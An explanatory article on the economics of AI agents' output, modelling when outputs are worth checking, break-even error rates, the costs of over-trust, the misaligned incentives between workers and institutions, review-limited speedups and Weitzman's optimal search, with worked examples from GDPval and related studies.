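# The expected value of AI agents' output when rare large wins are mixed with frequent costly errors

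## What is the expected value of an agent's output?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. A person sets a goal, such as repairing a program or proving a theorem, and the agent plans the work, runs the tools it needs and returns a finished result. Each result that someone could use, such as a code change, a proof or a bug report, is an *output*. Outputs cost so little that a company can order hundreds where it would once have paid a professional for one. A few may be very valuable, but many are wrong. Since a wrong output can look as finished as a right one, a skilled person has to spend time telling them apart.

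*Checking*, or verification, is any work done to find out whether an output is right and useful, such as running tests, reading the code, or redoing a calculation. The *error rate* is the share of outputs that are wrong or unusable before anyone checks them. An *escaped error* is one that reaches whoever uses the output, because it passed the check or nobody checked for it.

High error rates are common. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work. To pass, the result must be good enough for a paying client to accept, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the best agent met this standard on 16.1% of projects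 in mid-2026, up from 2.5% eight months earlier. It failed on the rest, about five projects in six, though some of that work may still have been partly useful.

Whether such work is worth ordering depends on its *expected value*, which is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. An output with a 2% chance of being worth $20,000 and a 98% chance of being worth nothing has an expected value of $400, although no single output is ever worth $400. The average over many independent outputs settles near that figure. The number of outputs this takes matters a good deal, as the arithmetic below shows.

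### What enters the account

Five amounts decide what a batch of outputs is worth:

- The cost of generating the outputs, which is mostly computing time.
- The value of the useful ones, meaning what they earn or what they save someone from paying for.
- The cost of each check, which is mostly skilled time.
- The cost of repair when a check finds an error. In the formal model of *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), the worker redoes the whole task by hand. A small flaw may need far less.
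- The loss from each escaped error, wherever it lands.

The *oversight cost*, which is easy to leave out, is the cost of specifying the task, checking and repairing the output, and redoing failed work. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) ran five AI models on 220 professional tasks from 44 occupations. If an AI judge rated an output at least as good as the expert's own work, they valued it at the expert's time multiplied by the median wage. Otherwise, they valued it at zero. The best model's outputs were worth an average of $74.19 a task, or $72.27 after subtracting about $2 for running the model. They did not subtract the cost of finding out which outputs were good.

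*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the same tasks, estimates the missing review cost. An expert took 404 minutes to do a task, at a cost of $361, and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt, at a cost of $86. Subtracting $86 from the $72.27 gain leaves an average loss of about $14 per output. This figure is rough because Zeinali and colleagues weight occupations by their share of the economy, and because the $86 comes from graders seeing a task for the first time, who are probably slower than a regular reviewer. Still, the review cost is similar in size to the gain, which makes the gain much less secure than it first looks.

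Patwardhan and colleagues also worked out what happens when an expert tries the model once, reviews the result and does the task by hand if it falls short. The expected cost is

model cost + review cost + (1 − success rate) × cost of doing the task by hand.

Running GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, cost under $1 a task, 474 times less than the expert, and its outputs beat the expert's in 39% of comparisons. With those figures, the formula gives an expected cost of about $307, against $361 for the expert working alone, so the saving shrinks from a factor of 474 to 1.18. For the older GPT-4o, with a success rate of 12.5%, the factor is 0.90, which means using the model costs more than having the expert do the task alone. The formula slightly lowers the estimated saving by treating every output that fails to beat the expert's as needing a full redo. It also raises the estimate by assuming that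 the review catches every error and by omitting the cost of catastrophic mistakes, an omission Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge.

Escaped errors are the hardest item to see, because somebody else usually bears the consequences. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who ask the same model for a one-page brief that takes ninety minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the companies' filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft, doesn't check it and finishes in six. The second analyst saves 28 more minutes than the first, but comes out ahead overall only if the two wrong figures do their eventual reader less than 28 minutes' worth of harm, which seems unlikely for anything a board might act on.

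Checking an output can cost more than generating it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that computing power drives down the cost of generation, while the cost of checking stays tied to human time. Everyone who needs to rely on an output must also check it themselves. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (Ma, 2026) points out that for a scientific paper, this means rebuilding an argument that the prose leaves implicit.

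### A batch of 100 outputs

Suppose an agent produces 100 outputs. Two are worth $20,000 each, 28 are worth $100 each and 70 are wrong. A perfect check costs $200 an output, and the user discards any output that fails. Each wrong output that the user accepts costs $500. This example leaves out the cost of generation, which at $2 an output would add only $200 for the batch.

The useful outputs are worth $42,800 in all. What the user keeps of that depends on what the user does with the batch:

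| What the user does | Value obtained | Cost of checks | Loss from escaped errors | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks everything at $200 each | $42,800 | $20,000 | $0 | $22,800 |
| Checks everything at $450 each | $42,800 | $45,000 | $0 | −$2,200 |
| Accepts everything | $42,800 | $0 | $35,000 | $7,800 |
| Discards everything | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

At $200 a check, checking everything is clearly best, even though seven outputs in ten are wrong. At $450 the same batch, with the same two large wins in it, loses $2,200 if the user checks it all. Nothing about the agent has changed between the first row and the second. (The general rule for when an output is worth checking needs more than these all-or-nothing choices, and comes in the next section.)

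The $7,800 from accepting everything may be too high, because it assumes that a large win pays its $20,000 even when nobody knows the output is right. This is true of some work, such as a code change that makes a shop's website faster, which brings in extra sales whether or not an engineer reviewed it. But a mathematician cannot build on a theorem whose proof is unchecked, and a company with 100 unsorted bug reports does not know which two to act on first. If the two large wins in the example pay nothing until someone confirms them, accepting everything brings in $2,800 from the small outputs and costs $35,000 in errors, for a loss of $32,200. For work of this kind, checking both stops the errors and turns a possible win into one that somebody can use.

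Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic ran its model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs cost just under $20,000 in total and turned up a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely, along with several dozen lesser findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, a number that, they write, "only makes sense with full hindsight". Nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the cost of finding the flaw should include a share of the cost of the whole search, plus what Anthropic pays human validators to confirm reports before they go to the software's maintainers.

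Carlini and colleagues also show how much an easy check can change the expected value of an agent's output. Most of the bugs they describe involve illegal use of memory, which a standard tool detects automatically while the program runs. Using that tool to sort the results, they had not yet found a false positive among such bugs. Most professional work has no equivalent check. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which concerns regulated firms, distinguishes tasks like copying fields out of documents, where an AI tool is worth using even if someone reviews every output, from tasks that call for judgement, where checking takes nearly as much effort as deciding.

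### Why experience misleads

The example fixed the number of large wins at two, but in practice the number varies from batch to batch. If each output independently has a 2% chance of being a large win, and the 28 small outputs and the $200 check stay the same, the chance that a batch of 100 contains no large win is 0.98^100, or about 13%. Such a batch earns $2,800 and costs $20,000 to check, for a loss of $17,200. Another 27% of batches contain exactly one large win and net $2,800. So about four batches in ten net $2,800 or less, although the average batch nets $22,800. About 14% of batches contain four or more large wins and net at least $62,800.

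A team that decides whether to continue after one batch is therefore relying largely on luck. Ten batches give a much clearer estimate of the average, but there is about a 76% chance that at least one of them contains no large win, and someone will have to explain that batch to whoever pays for the checking. Smaller trials are worse, because a person who judges the agent on 20 outputs will see no large win two times in three.

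These figures also assume that the chance of a win is the same everywhere, which makes the agent's results look steadier than they would be if it varied. Suppose half of all batches come from tasks that contain no large wins, while in the other half each output has a 4% chance of one. The average is still two large wins per batch, but 51% of batches have none. A user who cannot tell the two kinds of task apart would lose money on most batches, even though the average profit is $22,800 per batch.

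People seem to handle this badly even when the odds stay the same. In *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023) had students choose repeatedly between doors. One door always paid 4 points. Another paid 40 points a tenth of the time and otherwise nothing, so the two were worth the same on average. By the second half of the experiment, students picked the risky door in only 24% of choices. The best-fitting simulation they tried based each choice on about three remembered outcomes. If each outcome had a 2% chance of being a win, three remembered outcomes would include no wins 94% of the time.

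Applying this result to agents is a guess, since choosing doors for points is very different from running an engineering team. The neglect of rare outcomes was also weaker when the rare outcome was the most extreme one available, as a spectacular proof or a famous bug certainly is. But the students saw how many points the door they rejected would have given them, while a team that gives up on agents doesn't see what the agents would have produced.

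### Heavy-tailed value

Two sizes of win are a simplification. Real outputs range over many values, and the question is how much of the total sits at the top. *Heavy-tailed value* means a distribution of value in which a small share of outputs holds a large share of the total. The standard model is the Pareto distribution. Among outputs worth at least some minimum m, the chance that one is worth more than v is

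P(value > v) = (m / v)^a,

where a is the *tail exponent*. The smaller a is, the more slowly the chance of a huge value falls away. At a = 1.5, an output is about 32 times less likely to exceed ten times some value than to exceed the value itself. At a = 1.1 it is only about 13 times less likely.

The share held at the top follows in two steps. The most valuable fraction q of outputs are those above the value m × q^(−1/a), which comes from setting the formula equal to q and solving for v. For a above 1, the outputs above any value v hold a share (m / v)^(a−1) of the total. Put the first result into the second and the top fraction q holds

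q^(1 − 1/a)

of all the value. The survey *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives the same result with an exponent larger by one. At a = 1.5 the top 1% of outputs holds about 22% of the total. At a = 1.1 it holds about 66%. At or below a = 1 the formula breaks down, because the expected value is infinite and the average of any real sample depends mostly on its largest member.

A user can hardly tell from typical outputs which case applies. If the minimum value is $100, the median output is worth $159 at a = 1.5 and $188 at a = 1.1, a difference that few people would notice in daily work. The mean is $300 at a = 1.5 and $1,100 at a = 1.1.

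None of these studies gives a good direct estimate of a for agents' outputs. The tasks in GDPval have skewed values, with a median of $147, a mean of $391 and a maximum of about $32,000, but each task is priced by the labour it takes, so the figures don't capture outputs worth far more than that labour. Inventions may be a closer guide. *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (Scherer and Harhoff, 2000) examined eight data sets on the returns to innovations from companies and universities, in which the top 10% of innovations took between 48% and 93% of the total. If those returns followed a Pareto distribution exactly, a would lie between about 1.03 and 1.47. However, according to the power-law survey, many skewed quantities follow other curves, such as the log-normal, whose extreme tail is thinner, and a few dozen successes are rarely enough to show which curve is right.

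When a is below 2, a Pareto distribution has infinite variance, so averages over past outputs converge much more slowly than in the example with fixed $20,000 wins. The average of a typical sample falls below the true mean, because much of that mean comes from outputs too rare to appear in the sample. Ordering more outputs helps less than one would hope. Scherer and Harhoff concluded that substantial variability remains even in a portfolio of many projects.

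## When is an output worth checking, and how thoroughly?

A user with an unchecked output can throw it away, use it as it stands, or pay to find out whether it is right. Let p be the chance that the output is useful, W its value if it is, L the loss from accepting a wrong one, and k the cost of a perfect check. A user who checks keeps the output if it is right and drops it otherwise. The expected values are:

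- discarding: 0
- accepting: pW − (1 − p)L
- checking: pW − k

Checking beats discarding when its cost, k, is less than pW, the gain the user gives up on average by throwing the output away. It beats accepting when k is less than (1 − p)L, the loss the user takes on average by trusting the output. W doesn't affect this second comparison because pW is part of the expected value of both options and cancels. Checking is therefore the best choice only when k is less than both pW and (1 − p)L.

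In the batch of 100 outputs above, 30% were useful, with an average value of $1,427, and each wrong one cost $500. The expected gain from useful outputs, pW, is therefore $428 per output, and the expected loss from wrong ones, (1 − p)L, is $350, so a $200 check is well worth buying. At $400 a check, checking everything would still earn $28 an output, but accepting everything would be the better choice because it would earn $78. If an output has no value until someone confirms it, as with a proof, accepting it unchecked is worse than discarding it, and the user should be willing to pay up to $428 for a check.

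If W, L and the $200 price of a check are fixed, the best choice depends on the chance that the agent's output is useful. The user should discard the output unchecked if that chance is below 14% (k/W), accept it unchecked if the chance is above 60% (1 − k/L), and check it in between. A check is worth the most, $370, when the chance is about 26%, where accepting and discarding have the same expected value. If checks cost more than $370, the user should never buy one, and should discard every output below 26% and accept every output above it.

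The *break-even error rate* is the error rate below which checking costs more than the errors it would catch. Here it is k/L, or 40%. The rate is high because a wrong output costs only two and a half times as much as a check. If a wrong output cost $50,000, the break-even error rate would be 0.4%.

The analysis so far assumes that the user can't tell the outputs apart before checking them. Suppose a free automatic test splits the batch into 50 promising outputs, of which 55% are useful, and 50 poor ones, of which 5% are useful. Useful outputs have the same average value in both halves. The user should then check the promising half and discard the rest unchecked. This raises the net value of the batch from $22,800 to about $29,200, even though the user loses two or three useful outputs.

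The statistician W. Edwards Deming gave factories a rule for a version of this problem in his book *Out of the Crisis*, as SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains. Under the rule, a factory divides the cost of inspecting one incoming part by the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad one. It inspects no parts if the share of bad ones is below that ratio, and every part if the share is above it. In Deming's example, a television maker spent $0.30 testing each circuit, and a bad circuit cost $30 to put right later, so the break-even rate was 1%. Only 0.015% of the circuits were bad, but the company tested every one and wasted nearly $18 per television. In a department store, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500. One transaction in a thousand was wrong, twice the break-even rate, so the store should have checked them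 all.

Deming's ratio is the same as k/L. His rule has no discard option, because the factory needs the part and replaces any bad one. The rule is to inspect all the parts or none, because every part carries the same risk and the same costs, so if inspecting one is worthwhile, inspecting the rest is too. That reasoning fails if bad parts come in clusters, because inspecting a few then gives some information about the rest of the delivery.

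It also fails if the error rate drifts. SPC for Excel warns that a firm that has stopped inspecting must still sample often enough to know that the supplier's process is stable. Baudin (2017) describes factories that inspect everything from a new or distrusted supplier until matters improve, and nothing from a trusted one. An agent is a harder case than most suppliers because its error rate can change with the kind of task or the next model update. A user who has good reason to stop checking its outputs may need to start again a month later.

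### How long to check

Few checks are perfect, and few have a fixed price. A reviewer can usually read for two minutes or two hours, and each further minute makes it somewhat more likely that an error comes to light. Lijo models this choice for a worker who has a draft from an AI model and must deliver something at the end, so that the alternative to a bad draft is a repaired one. The model measures everything in minutes:

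- q is the model's error rate.
- V is the time the worker spends checking.
- κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there.
- R is the time it takes to repair an error once the worker has found it.
- c is the time that an escaped error costs later, whoever pays it. It is larger than R.

If there is an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ).

This formula comes from the theory of search that Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. It describes a search in which every minute has the same chance of success. The worker has a 63% chance of having found the error after κ minutes and an 86% chance after 2κ minutes.

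How long should the worker go on? After V minutes, the chance that the draft contains an error that the worker hasn't found is q × e^(−V/κ). One more minute would find such an error with a chance of about 1/κ, and finding it saves c − R minutes, because the worker pays for a repair instead of someone paying for the consequences. The next minute is therefore worth spending as long as

q × e^(−V/κ) × (c − R)/κ

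is greater than 1. At the very start V is 0, so the first minute is worth spending only if q is greater than

q† = κ / (c − R).

This is the break-even error rate again. Like k/L, it divides the cost of looking by what a catch would save. If q is above it, the worker should check until the chance of a hidden error has fallen to q†. Solving for V gives the best checking time:

V* = κ ln(q / q†).

Lijo's example sets κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 and c at 600, meaning an escaped error takes ten hours to unwind. The break-even error rate is then 5/590, or about 0.85%. With these values the formulas give:

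| Error rate of the model | Best checking time | Errors that escape | Expected total cost, including later losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% | 25.8 minutes |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% | 18.3 minutes |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% | 5.9 minutes |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% | 3.0 minutes |
| 0.1% | none | 0.1% | 0.6 minutes |

Surprisingly, the share of errors that reach the client (third column) stays the same as the model's error rate falls from 30% to 1%, although the work gets much faster. The worker always stops checking when the remaining risk no longer justifies another minute, and with a better model they just start closer to that point. Quality improves only once the error rate drops below 0.85% and the worker doesn't check at all.

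Making a model's work easier to check therefore reduces the number of errors that escape, provided the work still has to be checked. If sources or tests halved κ to 2.5 minutes, a worker facing a 10% error rate would check for 7.9 minutes instead of 12.3, and the escape rate would also halve, to 0.42%. At a 1% error rate, the worker would check for longer than before, about two minutes, because each minute of checking would catch more errors. The escape rate also falls if errors become more costly to whoever decides how long to check, or if repairs get cheaper.

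Because checking time depends on the logarithm of the error rate, each tenfold cut in the error rate saves the same 11.5 minutes of checking, provided the rate stays above break-even. When the stakes are high enough that a 0.1% error rate is still above break-even, going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy saves a checker as much time as going from 90% to 99%, though it raises a benchmark score by only a tenth as much.

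### Trusting the model too much

Suppose the model errs 10% of the time but the worker believes the figure is 1%, and so checks each draft for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3. Repairs also take slightly less time, so the worker appears to save about 12 minutes per draft. But 8.5% of drafts now go out with an error, ten times as many as with the longer check, and each extra error loses 590 minutes more than catching it would have. The extra errors lose an average of 45 minutes per draft, while the shorter check saves 11.5, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes.

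A worker who believes the error rate is m times lower than it is loses κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes per draft, as long as the worker still checks a little. By the same formula, a worker who thinks the model is ten times worse than it is loses only about 7 minutes per draft, all of it on needless checking. So a user who is unsure of an agent's error rate should lean towards the higher estimate.

The worker's timesheet shows the 12 minutes saved on every draft but not the trouble that one draft in twelve causes later, often for someone else. Lijo found the same pattern in an experiment with AI reviewers, which skipped most of their checks when told the drafts were more reliable than they really were.

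These results depend on Lijo's assumptions that a draft has at most one error that matters, repairs always work, the checker raises no false alarms, and the worker decides in advance how long to check. The exact results also depend on the exponential curve. When Lijo tried curves on which errors become easier or harder to find as the search goes on, checking time no longer followed the logarithm, and the escape rate changed with the model's error rate. If the worker stops at the first error found instead of setting a checking time in advance, the escape rate is slightly higher for a better model, at 0.84% when the model's error rate is 2% and 0.60% when it is 30%.

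The finding on over-trust is more robust because it holds for any detection curve. A worker who expects fewer errors checks for the same time or less and lets through at least as many errors. The exactly constant escape rate results from the particular curve used, so "Faster but not cleaner" is best read as a warning that quality can stand still while the model improves. Real searches can also be finished. Someone comparing nine figures with nine entries in a company's accounts can be certain of the result after the ninth, but the exponential curve never reaches certainty.

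### When the checker does not bear the loss

The assumption that seems least likely to hold is that the worker counts all the time lost to an escaped error, including other people's. Suppose the worker bears a tenth of the loss, 60 minutes out of 600. The worker's own break-even error rate is then 5/(60 − 10), or 10%, so the worker gains nothing by checking the output of a model that errs 10% of the time. Even though this worker knows the true error rate and reasons correctly, errors escape at a rate of 10% instead of 0.85%, and the expected loss to everyone together rises from 18 minutes per draft to 60.

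In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi build a fuller model around this gap. Their worker first decides whether to do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI system, and after delegating it decides how much effort to put into checking. If the check finds an error, the worker redoes the task. A delegated task therefore comes out right with probability

p_a + (1 − p_a) × φ × p_w,

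where p_a is the chance that the AI gets it right, p_w is the chance that the worker gets it right by hand, and φ is the chance that the check catches an AI error. More effort raises φ, with diminishing returns. The worker gains something from a success, loses something from a failure and pays for the effort. The employing institution has more at stake in the result and feels only part of the worker's effort.

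The worker ends up in one of three modes: manual work, delegation with checking, or delegation without it. The switches between them can be abrupt. A worker may delegate any share of the tasks, but each delegated task brings the same gain or loss compared with doing it by hand, so the best share is all or none, much as in Deming's rule. A tiny change in the worker's skill or in the AI can turn a small loss into a small gain and move the whole workload at once. (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi find that the switch becomes gradual if delegation gets more burdensome the more of it a worker does.)

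Their illustrative settings show how the institution can lose. The worker is right 75% of the time by hand and the AI 65%. A success is worth 8 units to the worker and a failure costs 6. For the institution the figures are 14 and 12, and it bears 30% of the worker's effort. Consider a worker who cannot spot the AI's errors, and for whom doing the task by hand takes 1.5 units of effort:

| | Worker's payoff | Institution's payoff |
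|---|---|---|
| By hand | 3.0 | 7.05 |
| Delegated, unchecked | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The worker delegates to gain 0.1 units, and the institution loses 2.15.

Improving the AI can make this worse at first. If the task takes the worker only 1 unit of effort, doing it by hand gives the worker a payoff of 3.5, and the worker ignores an AI that is 65% accurate. If the AI's accuracy rises to 70%, delegating without checking gives the worker 3.8, so the worker switches and the institution's payoff drops from 7.2 to 6.2. The institution's payoff recovers only when the AI's accuracy reaches about 74%, nearly the worker's own. An institution that judged the new AI by its test scores would see a five-point improvement and have no reason to expect worse results.

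More surprisingly, getting better at checking can also lower a worker's success rate. When the task takes 1.1 units of effort, a worker whose checking skill reaches a certain level switches abruptly from manual work to checked delegation. At that point the checks catch only about 30% of the AI's errors, so the success rate falls from 75% to about 73%. With somewhat more skill, the switch would benefit both sides. In this model, workers who are already good at checking gain the most from AI, and speed at doing the task by hand matters less than it used to.

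An institution that can observe checking can pay workers for it directly, which in the simulations narrows the range of conditions under which quality falls. Giving workers a larger share of the reward for success has mixed effects, depending on how well each of them can check. Neither remedy is simple in practice, because an institution can usually observe only how long a worker has a document open, not whether the worker is checking it.

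The only data in the paper come from one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases, once alone and once with an AI's predictions. A case counted as right only if the reading matched expert readers on all 14 conditions. The clinician got 44.7% right alone and 39.5% with the AI, and took about a third less time with it. The AI got 36.8% right by itself. The paper's model predicts that a weak checker will become faster and less accurate with AI, as this clinician did. But the accuracy gap is only two cases, and Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi use the data to illustrate how to fit the model, so the result isn't evidence that this kind of delegation is common. Their argument does establish that an institution can lose from AI even if none of its workers are careless or misinformed.

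### How far review limits the speedup

If people review every output, their reading time limits how much faster the work can get. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) repeated a finding from OpenAI's announcement of GDPval, the professional tasks described earlier, that leading models complete the tasks roughly a hundred times faster than experts. That figure compares only working times, and the model's working time is a small part of the user's wait. GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes per attempt and the expert's review takes another 109, while doing the task by hand takes 404. Even if every attempt were perfect, each task would still take 113.5 minutes, so the speedup could be at most 404/113.5, or about 3.6. An instant model would only raise this to 3.7.

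This is an instance of Amdahl's law from computing, according to which the part of a job that doesn't get faster limits the speedup of the whole.

The actual speedup depends on what the expert does with the tasks GPT-5 fails. If the expert tries GPT-5 once and redoes the 61% of tasks on which it falls short, the average time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 minutes, or about 360, a speedup of 1.12 over working alone. Patwardhan and colleagues also consider an expert who keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough. This takes 1/0.39 attempts on average, or about 291 minutes, for a speedup of 1.39.

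Either approach saves time only if the success rate exceeds 113.5/404, or 28%. This is the condition k < pW, where p is the success rate, k is the time spent on generation and review, and W is the 404 minutes saved by a success. Below that rate, repeated attempts lose more time than a single attempt. GPT-4o, with a success rate of 12.5%, gives a speedup of 0.87 with one attempt and 0.46 with repeated attempts, so an expert who kept asking it to try again would take more than twice as long as one who never used it.

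The repeated-attempts figure assumes that the model is as likely to succeed at a task it has just failed as at any other task. If a task is beyond the model, the expert could review many attempts without getting a good one. Patwardhan and colleagues point to an error in the other direction, since the expert would probably improve the instructions after each failure and get quicker at reviewing.

Newer models do much better on the tasks themselves. Patwardhan and colleagues reported in a 2026 update that the best model matched or beat the experts about 74% of the time. GPT-5.5, the subject of OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) in April, scored 84.9%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*. Putting these rates into the same formulas, and keeping GPT-5's generation time and the 109 minutes of review, gives:

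| Success rate | Speedup with one attempt | Speedup with repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 39% (GPT-5) | 1.12 | 1.39 |
| 74% (best model in the 2026 update) | 1.85 | 2.63 |
| 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 2.32 | 3.02 |
| 100% | 3.56 | 3.56 |

The rows are not strictly comparable because GDPval has two success measures, as Epoch AI explains. The 39% counts only wins over the expert, while the 74% also counts ties. If the 84.9% includes ties too, part of the apparent progress comes from an easier standard, though arguably a fairer one, since work as good as the expert's doesn't need redoing. Later models have gone further on GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's version of the test, where Claude Opus 5.5 leads with a score of 1866. But that score is an Elo-style rating, which ranks models against each other and gives no success rate to put into the formula. No success rate, however high, can lift the speedup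 above 3.6 while the review takes 109 minutes.

Most failures probably don't need a full redo. When other experts re-rated the GPT-5 attempts that had lost, their most common rating was acceptable but weaker than the human version, and they rated only about 29% bad or catastrophic. If the user redid only that 29%, the speedup with one attempt would be about 2.2 instead of 1.12. Lijo treats repair time as unknown, anywhere from none to a full redo, and concludes only that GPT-5's speedup is between 1.12 and 3.56.

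The 109-minute figure is also uncertain. It comes from graders who had to compare the model's work with a human's, and a reviewer with only one document to read might need half as long, which would raise the ceiling to almost 7. The calculation also leaves out the time needed to review the expert's own work. Adding another 109 minutes for that raises the ceiling to about 4.5. But the tasks arrived fully written out, and if an expert had to spend half an hour describing each one for the model, the ceiling would fall to 2.8.

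Skipping the review removes the ceiling, and the accept-or-check rule roughly shows when that would be sensible. About 3% of GPT-5's losing attempts were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, which is at most 1.8% of all its attempts. A review costs $86, so if reviews catch every catastrophe, they pay for themselves on those cases alone once the average catastrophe costs more than about $4,700. A wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud, two of the examples Patwardhan and colleagues give, could easily cost more than that, but a badly worded reply to a customer usually wouldn't.

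### What price of error makes the time worth saving?

A speedup doesn't measure the errors that remain after review, and neither does GDPval. To put time and errors on one scale, Lijo proposes the *break-even defect cost*, which is the time the AI saves per task divided by the increase in escaped errors per task. If a tool saves 18 minutes a task and lets through three more errors per hundred tasks, the figure is 18/0.03, or 600 minutes. The tool is worth using only if an escaped error does less harm, on average, than losing 600 minutes. Health economists use the same kind of ratio to decide whether a cheaper but less effective treatment saves enough money to justify the worse results.

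This figure has the advantage of requiring no theory of how people check. An auditor counts the errors in finished work done with and without the AI, without knowing which is which. The user then supplies the cost of an error, which only they can know.

Lijo applies it to an experiment with management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. They chose one task in advance because it looked like ordinary consulting work but lay outside what GPT-4 did well:

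| Group | Correct answers | Average time | Break-even defect cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes | – |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes | 49 minutes |
| GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes | 47 minutes |

The consultants with AI were faster, but using it made sense only if a wrong answer took less than about 48 minutes to catch and undo, which is longer than the whole task took without AI. A wrong recommendation would probably take longer than that to undo unless someone caught it before it reached the client. The overview of prompting saved the consultants a further 4.7 minutes but lowered their accuracy by another 10.6 percentage points, almost the same ratio of time saved to accuracy lost.

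This looks like over-trust, but the experiment can't establish that. The consultants may have known that GPT-4 was unreliable and decided that a research exercise wasn't worth much checking, which would be sensible for someone who bears little of the loss. Varying the stakes, or telling some of them the model's error rate, would have helped to separate the two explanations. The result is also weak evidence about consulting in general. On tasks that GPT-4 handled well, consultants in the same study worked about 25% faster and produced better work, so they didn't have to trade quality for speed. And GPT-4 is a 2023 model, so a current one might well get this task right. There is still a danger that an agent will fail at a task that resembles the ones it does well.

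The same ratio applies in reverse when AI makes people slower and more accurate. In a trial that Lijo cites, physicians using GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case and scored 6.5 points higher on the quality of their reasoning. Such help is worthwhile only if the harm from an error exceeds the break-even figure, as it often would in medicine. But the trial scored reasoning and didn't count wrong decisions, so the break-even figure, which is the two extra minutes divided by the errors avoided per case, can't be calculated.

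## What changes when a few outputs hold most of the value?

Sometimes nothing changes, because the rule for when to check an output depends on W, the average value of a useful output, and not on how evenly that value is spread. In the batch of 100 outputs above, two large wins accounted for $40,000 of the $42,800. If the 30 useful outputs had been worth $1,427 each, checking the whole batch at $200 an output would still have earned $22,800, and the break-even prices would have been the same.

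Two batches with the same average value are worth the same to a user, however that value is spread, only if four conditions hold. The values of the outputs have to be additive, so that using one output doesn't make another less useful. The user has to be risk-neutral, which means caring only about the average result. A team that would lose its funding after one batch without a win isn't risk-neutral, and should prefer the batch with evenly spread value. Each output has to get either one perfect check or none, and the user has to know the average already. The spread matters a great deal when outputs compete with each other, when a quick check can come before a slower one, or when the user has to learn the average from experience.

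### When the user needs only one output

A company that asks an agent for ten designs for the same web page will use only one. The batch is therefore worth as much as its best design, and each good design the company finds makes it less worthwhile to look at the rest.

Weitzman (1979) solved this problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* for a searcher with a set of closed boxes. Each box holds a reward of unknown size, but the searcher knows how likely each size is. The searcher pays a fee to open each box, can stop at any time, and keeps only the best reward found.

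Suppose the user already has an output worth z and could inspect another, of unknown value X, at a cost of k. If X turns out to be larger than z, the user gains X − z. Otherwise the user keeps the old output and gains nothing. Inspecting is therefore worthwhile as long as the average gain, E[max(X − z, 0)], is greater than k. The *reservation value* of the new output is the z at which the two are equal:

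k = E[max(X − z, 0)].

Weitzman proved that the searcher should next open the box with the highest reservation value, and should stop once the best reward found so far exceeds the reservation value of every closed box. Each box's reservation value depends only on that box, so the searcher can calculate each one separately.

For an output that is worth R with probability p and otherwise nothing, the equation becomes k = p(R − z), which gives

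z = R − k/p.

Here is how this works for an ordinary output and a long shot:

| | Ordinary output | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Value if right | $500 | $50,000 |
| Chance of being right | 0.8 | 0.005 |
| Average value | $400 | $250 |
| Reservation value at $40 a check | $450 | $42,000 |
| Reservation value at $300 a check | $125 | −$10,000 |

At $40 a check, the user should inspect the long shot first, although it is worth less on average. The term k/p is the average cost of finding one success if the user had an endless supply of such outputs. Finding a good long shot takes 200 checks on average, which cost $8,000 at $40 each and leave $42,000 of the $50,000 prize. At $300 each, the same search would cost $60,000, more than the prize, so the long shot isn't worth opening even if the user has found nothing else of value.

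With only these two outputs, the order hardly matters. Starting with the long shot earns $568.20 on average, and starting with the ordinary output and then inspecting the long shot anyway earns $568.00. But a user who starts with the ordinary output and stops if it is worth $500 earns only $402 on average. The loss from stopping early grows with the number of long shots. With 100 of them and plenty of ordinary outputs to fall back on, a user who follows Weitzman's rule earns about $16,800 on average, while one who starts with the ordinary outputs and stops at the first good one earns $450.

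Weitzman's example involves a research department choosing between two technologies for making the same product. Beyhaghi and Cai (2023), in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*, simplify it by leaving out delays and interest. Technology A costs 15 to develop and saves either 55 or 100, with equal probability. Technology B costs 20 and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. A is cheaper, saves more on average and always saves something, but its reservation value is 70 and B's is 140. Developing B first nets 78 on average, compared with 75 for developing A first.

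The low end of the distribution has no effect on the reservation value, z. A searcher who opens a box and finds a poor reward keeps what they had, so only rewards above z count. Spreading the rewards out while keeping the same average can therefore raise z but never lower it.

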